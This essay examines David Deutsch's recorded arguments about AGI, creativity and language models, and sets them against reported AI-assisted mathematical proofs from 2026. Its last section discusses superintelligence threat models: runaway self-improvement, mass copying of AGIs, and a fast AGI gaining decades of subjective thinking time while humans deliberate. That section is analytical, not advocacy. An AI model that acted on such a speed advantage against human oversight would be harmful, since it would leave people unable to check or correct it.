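# David Deutsch's talks and interviews on AGI, creativity and language models

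## The recordings and the theory of knowledge behind them

David Deutsch is a British physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of the quantum theory of computation, which studies what computers could do by using quantum physics. According to the short biography in Foresight's *David Deutsch on beauty, knowledge and progress*, he formulated a quantum version of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and specified an algorithm for a quantum computer. His two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), combine physics, computation, evolution and the theory of knowledge into a single worldview.

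Deutsch also holds an unusual position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with the full range of human thought, including the ability to create new explanations. He uses "explanation" to mean an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does, which excludes summaries of data and formulas that only predict. He thinks such a program is possible, but that nobody will write it until somebody explains how creativity works. He does not think large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead to AGI. He also does not accept the usual arguments that AI will wipe out humanity.

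### The recordings

Deutsch has made many of these arguments in conversation, and it matters who was questioning him. In *David Deutsch*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released in January 2022, Dwarkesh Patel disputed his views at length and linked a written rebuttal to the episode. The investor Naval Ravikant, an admirer, wanted to record the ideas for lay listeners in *David Deutsch* (2023), and he returned to them with Brett Hall in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024). Lulie Tanett (2023), in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*, asked how Deutsch's view of AI differs from the prevailing one. Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* pairs Deutsch with his most useful opponent, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who shares his confidence in progress but doubts that AGI is a coherent idea.

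The later conversations took place after chatbots had become everyday tools. Sam Harris (2025) discussed superintelligence and alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend) with Deutsch in *Strange Truths*, a conversation mostly about other things. Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, and Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, interviewed Deutsch in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast*. Three weeks after the episode's release, a publisher in Berlin surprised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes the exchange. The most sustained discussion of AI risk is *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, whose Audible listing gives no date or host. The most recent event is a small-group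 discussion in TCS's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, a programme under the Oxford physicist Shivaji Sondhi.

| Date | Recording or event | AI question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2022 | Patel | Could an AGI think anything that people cannot? How powerful can narrow AI be? |
| 11 February 2023 | Naval | Does anyone have a theory of AGI? Is disobedience its mark? |
| 8 April 2023 | Tanett | How does AI differ from AGI? Why is the Turing test not a test? |
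| 19 December 2023 | Walker, with Pinker | Is AGI coherent and possible? Would it obey? |
| 17 February 2024 | Naval, *The Deutsch Files III* | Is creativity only recombination? What if AGIs copy themselves? |
| 12 May 2025 | Harris | Prospects of superintelligence; the alignment problem |
| 3 September 2025 | Sana | Do LLMs do what people do? What would a sign of AGI look like? |
| 24 September 2025 | Telecom Live on Altman in Berlin | Would solving quantum gravity show general intelligence? |
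| 30 July 2026 | TCS | Limits of the LLM paradigm |
| Undated | *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* | Would an AGI's values converge with human ones? |

The dates in the table are release dates, except for the Berlin event and the 2026 discussion. Tyler Cowen raised one of the themes, the prospect of an AI slave rebellion, with Deutsch in April 2021, before any of the entries in the table.

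### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper held that someone with a problem conjectures a solution, then looks for errors in it by argument and experiment. Observation can refute a conjecture or pose a new problem, but it cannot supply the conjecture. Popper was arguing against induction, the idea that a scientist collects observations, notices a regularity and generalises it into a theory. Deutsch said much the same to Altman. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that science "is not about extracting theories from data."

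Any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many theories, including theories that disagree about the next observation. The observations alone therefore cannot determine which theory a scientist ends up with, so something else must have produced it. Few philosophers would dispute this old argument, but Deutsch goes further and applies it to all learning. In the Sana interview he rejects what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, in which a teacher pours knowledge into a pupil. He says the pupil has to conjecture what the teacher means, using the teacher's words and behaviour as clues, which is why everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language. Deutsch told Naval that a mathematical discovery is also a conjecture, about what is necessarily true, and that mathematics is special because of its subject matter, not because of how people come to know it.

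Deutsch argues that theories don't come from the data, and he doesn't think they are just recombinations of older theories either. Naval said that the idea of creativity as just mixing things together keeps coming back, and he blamed Steve Jobs for some of its popularity. Deutsch objected only to the word "just". If every idea were only a recombination of earlier ones, he said, the skyscraper would already have been present when our ancestors were banging rocks together. He made the same point about evolution, where the functions of a pterodactyl were not present in its flightless ancestors and were new when flight evolved.

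A defender of recombination could accept this whole reply. The pterodactyl was really new, but it arose through small changes to old material, plus selection, with no single step that looks creative. The defender could say that this process is what they meant by recombination. To distinguish what people do from what evolution does, Deutsch also needs the idea of explanation.

Deutsch argues that natural selection can reach a design only if every intermediate creature survives. In his 2023 conversation with Naval, he contrasts the boiling liquid that the bombardier beetle squirts at its enemies with the campfire. The beetle's defense could evolve gradually because squirting cold water already helps and warmer water helps a bit more. Half a campfire is useless, so no species has ever made one except humans and close extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals, though many would have benefited.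 A person with an explanation can skip the intermediate stages. An aeronautical engineer who wonders on the drive to work whether wings could be made of paper can reject the idea by lunchtime without crashing a plane.

Patel raised a harder case, a cat that has never seen another cat open a door but climbs onto a counter and leaps at the handle. He asked whether the cat is making a conjecture and using the door as the experiment. Deutsch said it is not. He argued that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest also meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and copes because its genes hold an extremely sophisticated program for turning new inputs into suitable behaviour. The next wolf would do the same thing in the same circumstances. But animals can't tell a story about the chase, in his view, and he counts storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

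The answer is consistent, but it makes creativity harder to identify. If a sufficiently good fixed program can account for any new and clever behaviour, behaviour is not decisive evidence of creativity, in a cat or in anything else, without knowing how it came about.

### Why an AGI program must exist

Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible makes no use of Popper. It comes from the theory of computation, and he told Walker that he finds it so obvious that he has to fill in the steps in case one of them puzzles somebody. Set out in order, it goes like this:

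1. Universal computers exist. These are machines that people can program to perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
3. The brain is a physical object, and thinking is a computation that it carries out.
4. So some program would make a universal computer think as people think, and that program is an AGI.

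An ordinary laptop is close enough to a universal computer for this purpose. It has finite memory and will eventually break down, but nobody runs into those limits in normal use. The claim about physical objects is better supported than most premises in philosophy, because Deutsch proved, as he put it to Naval, that if quantum theory is true then the Turing conjecture is true in physics. A universal quantum computer can compute whatever any physical object can, and a classical universal computer can compute the same classical functions, though it may take vastly longer to compute some of them.

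A sceptic will challenge the step of treating thought as computation. Deutsch defends it with a thought experiment in the Patel interview. Suppose love depends on a special piece of brain hardware that somebody is born without. Like every other part of the brain, that piece interacts with the rest through electrical signals and chemical concentrations. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could therefore replace it, and the person could love. In Walker, Pinker asked whether such a system would feel anything or whether there might be "no one home". Deutsch pointed to his own head and said there was nothing there but computation. This is an assertion, and someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue has no reason to accept it. They could still grant that the program would reason, argue and invent as people do, which is all that the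 possibility of AGI requires.

In December 2023 Deutsch said that universality "proves" that an AGI program exists. Two months later he said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI. These statements seem inconsistent, but they are compatible if one reads the proof narrowly, as showing only that some program can compute whatever the brain computes, whether or not anyone has described it. That proof needs no definition of intelligence, but it also gives no information about what the program is like.

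### The missing knowledge

Pinker said that a universal machine could in theory converse in any language, drive a car and change a baby, but only with arbitrary amounts of time and computing power, and that no engineering company will get to AGI by building a universal Turing machine. Deutsch agreed, but said Pinker had left out the main thing the machine would lack, knowledge. A universal computer can speak any language only in the sense that somebody can program it to. It starts with almost nothing built in, however large its memory. Big enough computers already exist, so the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

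Deutsch is probably right about computing power. The brain runs the program for general intelligence on about 20 watts, so that program cannot need astronomical resources unless the brain relies on quantum effects that an ordinary computer would take extremely long to simulate.

His account of the missing knowledge is more open to challenge. He told Naval in 2023 that nobody will program a functionality they cannot specify. In 2025 Hellermark asked what a sign of progress would look like, and Deutsch said it would be a book or paper, not something in a machine, that explained what characterises an AGI and why a program with that property would be one. Yet in the same Sana conversation he said that human creativity evolved because it let early people acquire one another's cultural knowledge, and that they turned it to invention only much later. On that account, evolution produced a program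 for general intelligence without a specification or a theory. Deutsch can fairly reply that evolution took an enormously long time and that engineers are not evolution. But his account still implies that a theory is not strictly necessary, so he needs a separate argument that no automated search or training process could do what natural selection did.

Deutsch corrected Pinker for calling intelligence an algorithm. In mathematics, Deutsch said, an algorithm has to halt once it has computed the function it was designed to compute, and thinking need not do either. If he is given an unsolved problem in physics, he may come back after a year with a solution, with nothing, or with the news that the problem is insoluble. "I am a computer program," he concluded, but not one running an algorithm. Pinker accepted this and said he had only meant a mechanism. The failure to halt does not by itself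 set thinking apart from other programs, since an operating system also runs until somebody switches it off. It matters more that thinking need not compute a function chosen in advance. If nobody can write down beforehand what the right output of thinking would be, there is no list of correct outputs to check a candidate AGI against.

This is also where Deutsch distinguishes AI from AGI. When Patel opened by asking about "AIs", Deutsch first suggested that Patel meant AGIs. A brain, a chess engine and an LLM all have the power of a universal Turing machine, but they run different programs. For Deutsch, an AI is a tool that applies existing knowledge to a task with a defined objective, much as a person adds 357 to 753 without needing to think. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and conjectures it while working. A program that could do that in any field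 would be a person, with a person's rights. Deutsch still finds LLMs useful, and estimates that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them.

### Pinker's case for specialised machines

Pinker's deeper complaint was that nobody should want artificial general intelligence, because the word "general" conceals a mistake. He argued in Walker that intelligence is a gadget, or a set of gadgets, that solves certain problems in certain environments and does badly at others. People mistake it for a substance because psychologists use IQ tests to measure something called general intelligence, and Einstein had more of it than the average person. They then imagine purifying it and putting more of it into a computer. Specialisation is everywhere in the body and in technology because it is efficient. Nobody wants one machine that both flies people across the Atlantic and performs brain surgery, and Pinker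 thought it equally wrong-headed to hope that ChatGPT would eventually learn to drive.

Deutsch answered with the example of his washing machine. Half a century ago, its electronics would have been a custom circuit board that could only run a washing machine. Then microprocessors became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program a universal computer to act as the controller than to design a special circuit. He suggested that intelligence might make a similar jump to universality because universality is convenient. Pinker said he would not advise anyone to play video games on that chip. Deutsch conceded that universality does not extend to input and output, and that high-end graphics may always need its own hardware, but he held that the underlying computation could still be general.

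The washing machine example is a good one about hardware but a weak reply to Pinker, because the chip in the machine runs a program that does one thing. Universal hardware running specialised software is roughly what Pinker was recommending. The low price of microprocessors is also no reason to expect a general *mind* to be cheaper or better than a collection of narrow ones.

Deutsch gave a better answer a little later, when the two were arguing about obedience. He said that nobody can tell in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will need. Someone asked in 1900 how the world would produce as much electricity as it wanted in 2000 would not have mentioned uranium. A machine built that year to work on electricity, and unable to think about uranium, would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker granted that such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, and shifted his objection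 to its goals. In granting this, he gave up much of the case for specialised mechanisms, at least for problems whose solutions lie outside the field where people first look. His point still holds for driving or washing clothes.

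## Why he says language models are not a step towards AGI

If evolution produced general intelligence without a theory of it, Deutsch needs a reason to think that training a neural network could not do the same. In the interviews he gives examples of behaviour that looks creative but in his view is not, and describes his own experience of ChatGPT, but he does not set out his reason as a single argument.

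### What he counts as creativity

In December 2023 Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative" and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his own website. Deutsch replied, in Walker, that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before, because there are so many numbers. So novelty alone is easy to produce. But the calculator example is a weak answer to Pinker, who presumably admired the poem because it was good, not merely because it was new.

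In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, Patel had asked Deutsch about a harder case, in which somebody trains a narrow system on financial history and it makes a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch replied that the value would come from the owner's idea of how to search for trades nobody else could see, and that the machine would deserve no more credit than a paperclip does for making its inventor rich. Patel objected that DeepMind's game-playing programs had started from an almost blank neural network, so nobody had given them the winning moves. Deutsch accepted this for chess but not for the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, at a time when most people thought it would not work. He said that an AGI could have had that idea but no lesser AI could.

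Deutsch groups the wolf in the unfamiliar forest and the cat at the door handle with the calculator, because both animals run sophisticated inherited programs and neither has an explanation. He added the example of a dog caught in a bush, which shakes itself until it comes free because it has no concept of making matters briefly worse to get out. He thought evolution could easily have given dogs that trick if their ancestors had often needed it. Patel suggested that the cat might have a bounded form of creativity, and that human creativity might also be bounded, only less tightly. Deutsch answered that a cat's ancestors probably needed clever programs for getting through undergrowth. That may explain the cat's behavior, but it doesn't address whether human creativity is bounded too.

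Deutsch's examples of creativity are Darwin and Mozart. In *The Deutsch Files I*, he told Naval that the words "natural" and "selection" already existed, but Darwin gave them a new meaning, and afterwards anyone could state the solution to an ancient problem in a paragraph. *On the Origin of Species* is one of all the possible books, but Darwin did not find it by searching through them, and nobody could have. Deutsch guessed that ChatGPT, given the book's first sentence, would write a page of good English that added nothing to that sentence. In a later conversation with Naval, he said that if Mozart were alive, his next great work would lie outside anything an AI could synthesise from the existing ones. Deutsch would rather see a program that conjectured what problem Mozart was trying to solve.

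Deutsch said that a bold conjecture usually fails, but that a creative thinker knows how to use the failure to make a better one. He thought existing systems could not do this, which is the most testable claim he has made about creativity.

He also argues that nobody can define creativity. Anyone who wrote down a definition could build a formal system to meet it, but that system could never produce anything outside the definition. His example is Gödel's theorem, which shows that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some arithmetical statements undecided. He says a machine given only those axioms would never produce the theorem, because Gödel had to step outside them and explain something about them.

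The example supports his argument less well than it seems to. Logicians have shown that the standard axioms can prove a coded version of Gödel's own theorem. The machine would lack the idea for the coding, but the axioms do not prevent it from having one. The general argument also rules out too much. Deutsch says that he is a computer program, and a program's text limits what it can do as firmly as any definition would. If such limits prevented creativity, he could not be creative either.

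### Creativity as a way of learning from other people

Deutsch comes closest to describing what the human program does when he explains how creativity evolved. In Sana, he begins with the puzzle of why technology hardly improved for nearly all the time that creativity has existed. He thinks genes alone could not have produced the technology that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals made, so creativity must have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps for as long as two million.

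Deutsch says creativity evolved for receiving memes, the pieces of cultural knowledge that people pick up from one another. An ape can copy a simple movement but fails when the action has a complex purpose, which early people could work out. They used their creativity almost entirely for questions such as what another person wanted from them, and hardly ever wondered whether there was a better way to make a campfire.

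Söderström put this in machine-learning terms, saying that a learner who grasps the explanation needs only a few examples, while an imitator needs many. Deutsch agreed. The contrast does apply to LLMs, which train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

But the same account also gives his critics their best argument. Natural selection favored early people who could pick up what others knew, and a general ability to explain things evolved as a by-product. Developers train an LLM to predict what people will write, which often depends on what the writer means. Deutsch would deny that this training produces any understanding. He may be right, but his account of how understanding arose in people doesn't support that denial.

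### What he has said about ChatGPT

Deutsch finds chatbots useful. When he recorded *The Deutsch Files I*, the newest model he had seen was GPT-4, and he was using ChatGPT many times a day and still discovering uses for it. He had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good. But he told Naval that ChatGPT "never was intelligent" and did not understand what it had just said. He saw only a large increase in quality, like the faster acceleration a driver gets after switching to an electric car. People thought it had crossed a threshold because the improvement came so suddenly.

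Part of Deutsch's evidence came from trying to get ChatGPT's image tool to make a picture for a book, showing Socrates sitting among his friends with the young Plato. The tool put Socrates on a sort of throne. Deutsch asked for him to sit at the same level as everyone else and for Plato, who may have been a wrestler, to be a bit taller. In the next version Socrates sat lower but was still the tallest, and Plato no longer had a shirt. Three or four more prompts failed to restore it. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist understands an instruction to change this to that.

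The image tools of that period generally drew a new picture from a rewritten description each time instead of editing the old one. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the language model understood, and even weaker evidence about later models.

Naval put the AI researchers' case to him. With enough computing power, they say, a network stops memorising sums and builds an internal circuit for addition, and once it has video, touch and a robot body it will learn as babies do. Deutsch said this was "precisely not how human babies learn." He compared the model to students who practise for maths tests until they have a feel for the questions but never learn any maths. It could recite an encyclopedia's definition of multiplication and then be unable to follow it. He then made a prediction:

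> "So, if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong."

He did not expect them to prove it "or anything like it", though he thought they might do amazing things while trying.

His view had changed little by the later recordings. In February 2024 he told Naval that AGI would not come from masses of computing power, and that if he knew how, he could write the program on the computer he already owned. In September 2025 he complained in Sana that people think he is "down on LLMs". He thinks they are going in a great direction and expects them to speed up progress as printing and the internet did, but he says this direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. His TCS discussion on 30 July 2026 was about the limits of the LLM paradigm.

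Söderström challenged Deutsch on this, arguing that since LLMs produce output that looks like ours, either they do what we do or engineers have found another way to get the same results. He considered the first explanation simpler because engineers copied the biological neuron. That argument is not very strong, since an artificial neuron is a drastic simplification of a real one. But Deutsch mostly just denied that LLMs do what people do, adding that a lot of what people do, such as mental arithmetic, is itself mindless. His answer explains why an uncreative machine might match people on uncreative work, but it gives no way to tell whether a given piece of good work involved creativity.

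### The Turing test and the Berlin exchange

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Söderström observed that many people would now struggle to tell an LLM from a human. Deutsch said Turing meant the game as an intuition pump, a story to show people who thought AGI impossible that their view was inconsistent, and never as a test. He thought Turing would have accepted at once that something could pass without being an AGI and that an AGI could fail. This reading of Turing is perhaps too generous, because he offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, but the logical point is sound. An AGI might fail, for example, because it is bad at imitating people or does not want to.

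On 24 September 2025, however, Deutsch seemed to accept a test. Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live reports that Mathias Döpfner asked Altman on stage about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then brought Deutsch in on a live link. Deutsch argued that real intelligence means creating knowledge, and Einstein's general relativity came up as an example.

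Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman's response to the example. He imagined that in a few years a model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether this would be enough to convince Deutsch if "it still just looked like a language model output" but the solution was real. Deutsch agreed that it would.

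Windows Central objected that a model might solve quantum gravity but be poor at much else. Deutsch has less reason to worry about this because he thinks that whatever lets people create one deep explanation also lets them create others. On that view, a single clear case would be strong evidence of the general ability.

A more serious difficulty is that Deutsch has said behaviour is not a test, so it is unclear whether he can accept Altman's example at all. His partial answer, according to The Decoder, is that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". The Decoder also quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations." Altman had included such a story by specifying that GPT-8 would explain why it chose the problem. Without that history, a correct theory could be the product of an inherited program or a blind search. The story is supposed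 to explain how the behaviour came about, which the cat could not do.

But the story is also output, and a language model can write a persuasive account of why it picked a problem whether or not the account is true. People do this too. For Deutsch's criterion to work, somebody would have to check the story against what the system did. This is at least partly feasible with an AI, because its developers can keep a complete record of its prompts and working.

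His agreement also weakens his claim, in the interview that Sana released three weeks earlier, that the sign of AGI would be a theory and would not be in the machine. The two are compatible if a theory would show that people knew how to build an AGI, while GPT-8's story would show that they already had one. But then he has allowed that a language model could turn out to be an AGI before anybody understands creativity. If he means what he said to Altman, he can't hold as firmly to what he told Naval in 2023, that nobody will program what they cannot specify.

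### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that Deutsch had mentioned. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed it the next day.

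If we take Deutsch at his word, he was wrong, at the very least about the claim he was defending when he made the prediction. A system that does mathematics like a student drilled for tests would not contribute to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. No news report in the weeks after the announcement appears to quote him on it.

Deutsch might say that a person proved the Riemann hypothesis with an excellent tool. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives this some support. By his own account, Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the search towards a setting where he could hope to combine two ideas, while Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. They collaborated, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of the creativity was Alpöge's.

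But Deutsch had added "or anything like it", and the systems behind some of the year's other proofs worked with less human help. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The day before OpenAI published, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result obtained with Alpöge and accused OpenAI of misconduct, according to Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have been working out a human idea.

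OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new idea. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

This is awkward for Deutsch's paperclip argument because something in the system's operation produced the construction. The owner of an arbitrage program has at least had an idea about arbitrage, but the developers of a general-purpose model need not have had any ideas about unique games, so the construction did not come from them. Deutsch cannot easily say that it came from the training data either, because he holds that new theories are never in the data.

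The answer that best fits the rest of his philosophy is evolution. He accepts that variation and selection created the pterodactyl's wing without any explanation, and a model that generates huge numbers of attempts and keeps whatever survives checking might be doing something similar. The Riemann proof looks a bit like this. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So we know that the hypothesis is true without yet knowing why. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that nothing should count as a proof unless people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it.

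Their definition is stricter than necessary, since the Lean code establishes the theorem whatever we call it. But Deutsch could use their distinction to say that AI has produced mathematical knowledge without explanations. That argument would be stronger for the Riemann hypothesis than for unique games, because in the latter an expert could pick out the central construction and recognise it as new.

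Deutsch cannot defend the view that language models produce nothing new, and they have also solved very hard problems that people set them. He can still rely on the part of Altman's example about choosing the problem and explaining the choice. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. It lists "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among November's AI-assisted results, but Altman's example required a real solution to a problem the model had chosen itself.

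The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this line of defence. Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. The charge is only partly fair to Deutsch. He was already stressing the choice of problems in September 2025, more than a year before the proof, but he attached no such condition when he named the Riemann conjecture.

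No model has yet chosen a great problem for itself, but it is also hard to know what that shows. Companies build LLMs to work on what their users ask for, and a laboratory paying for thousands of agents normally tells them what to prove. Almost nobody has given such a system a large budget and let it choose what to work on.

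## Superintelligence, runaway growth and the probability of extinction

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People who worry about it usually imagine a superintelligence, a mind well beyond the systems behind the 2026 proofs and as far above ours as ours is above an ant's. Deutsch thinks that no such mind can exist, that self-improvement will not lead to runaway growth in intelligence, and that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an existential catastrophe.

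### Ants, apes and people

Deutsch's case against the ant comparison starts with hardware. In his interview with Patel, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that there may be aspects of reality our brains cannot grasp, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answered him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted at length in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He says that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which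 Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural." He concludes that people are universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation.

The Church-Turing thesis, the principle that a universal machine can compute anything computable, is not enough to establish this conclusion. A chess engine runs on universal hardware too, so Deutsch needs a further claim about the program that people run. His admirers sometimes present the conclusion as a result about computers, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says that it "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis".

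Deutsch makes that claim more tentatively in the book than in the interviews. In the book he calls it a guess that every AI (his word then for an AGI) would be a general-purpose explainer, and he allows that other levels of universality are conceivable. He assumes there are none because explanation, consciousness and the rest seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump.

The appeal to the supernatural does not complete the argument. Chimpanzees will never understand quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural, so a theory could be true and natural but beyond us. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees create no explanations at all, which makes them a poor precedent for a creature that can explain some things but not others. That is a good reply to Rees's example, and it leaves no known case of a second barrier, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

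Contributors to the online discussion also doubted that computing something amounts to understanding it. One said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than anyone can picture, and still have nothing to say about the result. Another granted that with enough added hardware his future self could come to understand anything, but said that this future self could not explain it to him now, just as he could not explain the physics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten. He said the kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic but would have no idea why he was doing it.

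Deutsch could accept the kindergarten example, since the child did grow up. But the example also shows that minds with the same potential can differ greatly in ability at any given moment.

### Literacy, twins and faster brains

Patel published an essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, two weeks before the interview came out. He argues that the universal explainer hypothesis must be wrong because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. The podcast episode *Computational and Explanatory Universality (IQ part 2)* calls Patel's alternative "Hardware+Scaling" and credits him with admitting that it also has problems.

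In the interview, Patel brought up the National Adult Literacy Survey, which placed between 21 and 24% of Americans in its lowest band. He said these people could not find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that if the figure is 24% of the population, the cause is "definitely not hardware". He accepts hardware limits only for people who have brain damage or have used up all their memory or speed. He thinks everyone else is missing a program, and may not want it enough to acquire it. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never go through the process of learning it, whereas some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

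Patel found it mysterious that people would choose low scores and badly paid work, and thought it simpler to say they had less cognitive power. Deutsch answered that a culture builds its jobs around what its educated members already know. He said a company with 5,000 doors could label each one in a different language, but it uses only one. Nobody infers from this that people who can't read the signs have defective brains.

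Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, despite its smaller memory, though he thought doing so would be highly immoral.

The literacy figures are weak evidence against Deutsch. The survey tested English, so its low scorers included immigrants who read well in another language, and a low score doesn't show much about what somebody could have learned. Patel raised a stronger objection, that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one would get from testing the same person on two days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers control for only a few of the possible causes. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to something in the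 child's appearance that identical twins share.

He is right that twin studies alone can't rule this out. But he hasn't said what the feature is or why parents in different families would respond to it the same way, and an unknown cause could account for almost any correlation. Later in the same interview he rejects the idea that simulating a brain is impossible, since an unexplained claim like that "could be applied to anything," and he should hold his own suggestion to the same standard.

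Deutsch could also concede that some people's brains are faster or have more memory without giving up his main claim, because he already accepts that minds can differ in these ways. But this would weaken his position elsewhere, because if modest differences in hardware have large effects on what people achieve, the much larger differences between a brain and a data centre could matter a great deal, even if both can in principle understand the same things.

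Early on, Patel said he doubted that people could easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. He proposed returning to the point, but they never did. Deutsch came closest to answering him three years later in Sana, where he said that a very fast AGI is simply an AGI with a fast computer, "and a human can have a fast computer." But the AGI's thoughts would run on that computer, while a person would still read the computer's output at human speed. To catch up, people would need a connection that speeds up thinking or a way of moving a mind onto a chip, and nobody has either.

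Suppose an AGI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, so that it experiences a subjective year in about 8.8 hours. If a human colleague takes five minutes to answer a question, the AGI waits three and a half subjective days. If a government spends 30 days deciding how to respond to it, the AGI has 82 subjective years to think. None of this requires ideas that humans could never understand. Deutsch may be entirely right that the two minds are equal in principle, but that won't protect anyone in the period before people can augment themselves. Whether the AGI would want to harm people is a separate question about its values.

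### Could intelligence run away?

In Walker, Deutsch called runaway growth "one of the least plausible parts" of the doom scenario. In the usual version, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Pinker objected that knowledge about the world has to come from the world, and only as fast as events there unfold. A clinical trial, for example, can't show whether a treatment works until the patients have responded to it. Deutsch agreed and applied the point to the AI's own hardware, since better chips require scientific experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks.

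In Sana, Deutsch said that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite still has to wait three years.

Hellermark suggested copying as another source of acceleration and asked whether a billion intelligences at Deutsch's level would be a massive advantage. Deutsch thought two might be. He cited the law of comparative advantage, which he took to mean that people are economically valuable because they differ, so clones would only compete for the same dream job. Söderström asked whether two copies thinking in parallel would at least achieve more than one. Deutsch said they would be doing the same thing, and that a second lifetime after the first would be better.

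This misapplies the economics. Comparative advantage explains why people with different abilities gain by trading. It doesn't imply that a second copy of a good surgeon is worthless, especially in a town with a long waiting list. Copies can also split up a problem, and they stop being identical once they learn different things. Deutsch makes a better point when he says that the world already has billions of creative people and wastes most of their creativity. A society that wasted AGIs' creativity in the same way would gain little from having more of them.

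The argument from experiments is sound for chips but weaker for software. A researcher with an idea for training models better can test it on existing computers, often within hours or days. If Deutsch's own computer could already run an AGI, as he believes, the largest advance would need no new hardware.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the objection. In a discussion with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, transcribed by A Letter a Day, he said that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training. He still guessed that the loop would close faster than people imagine, because AI is taking over the coding and increasingly the research. He could easily see it taking a few years, but found it hard to see it taking longer.

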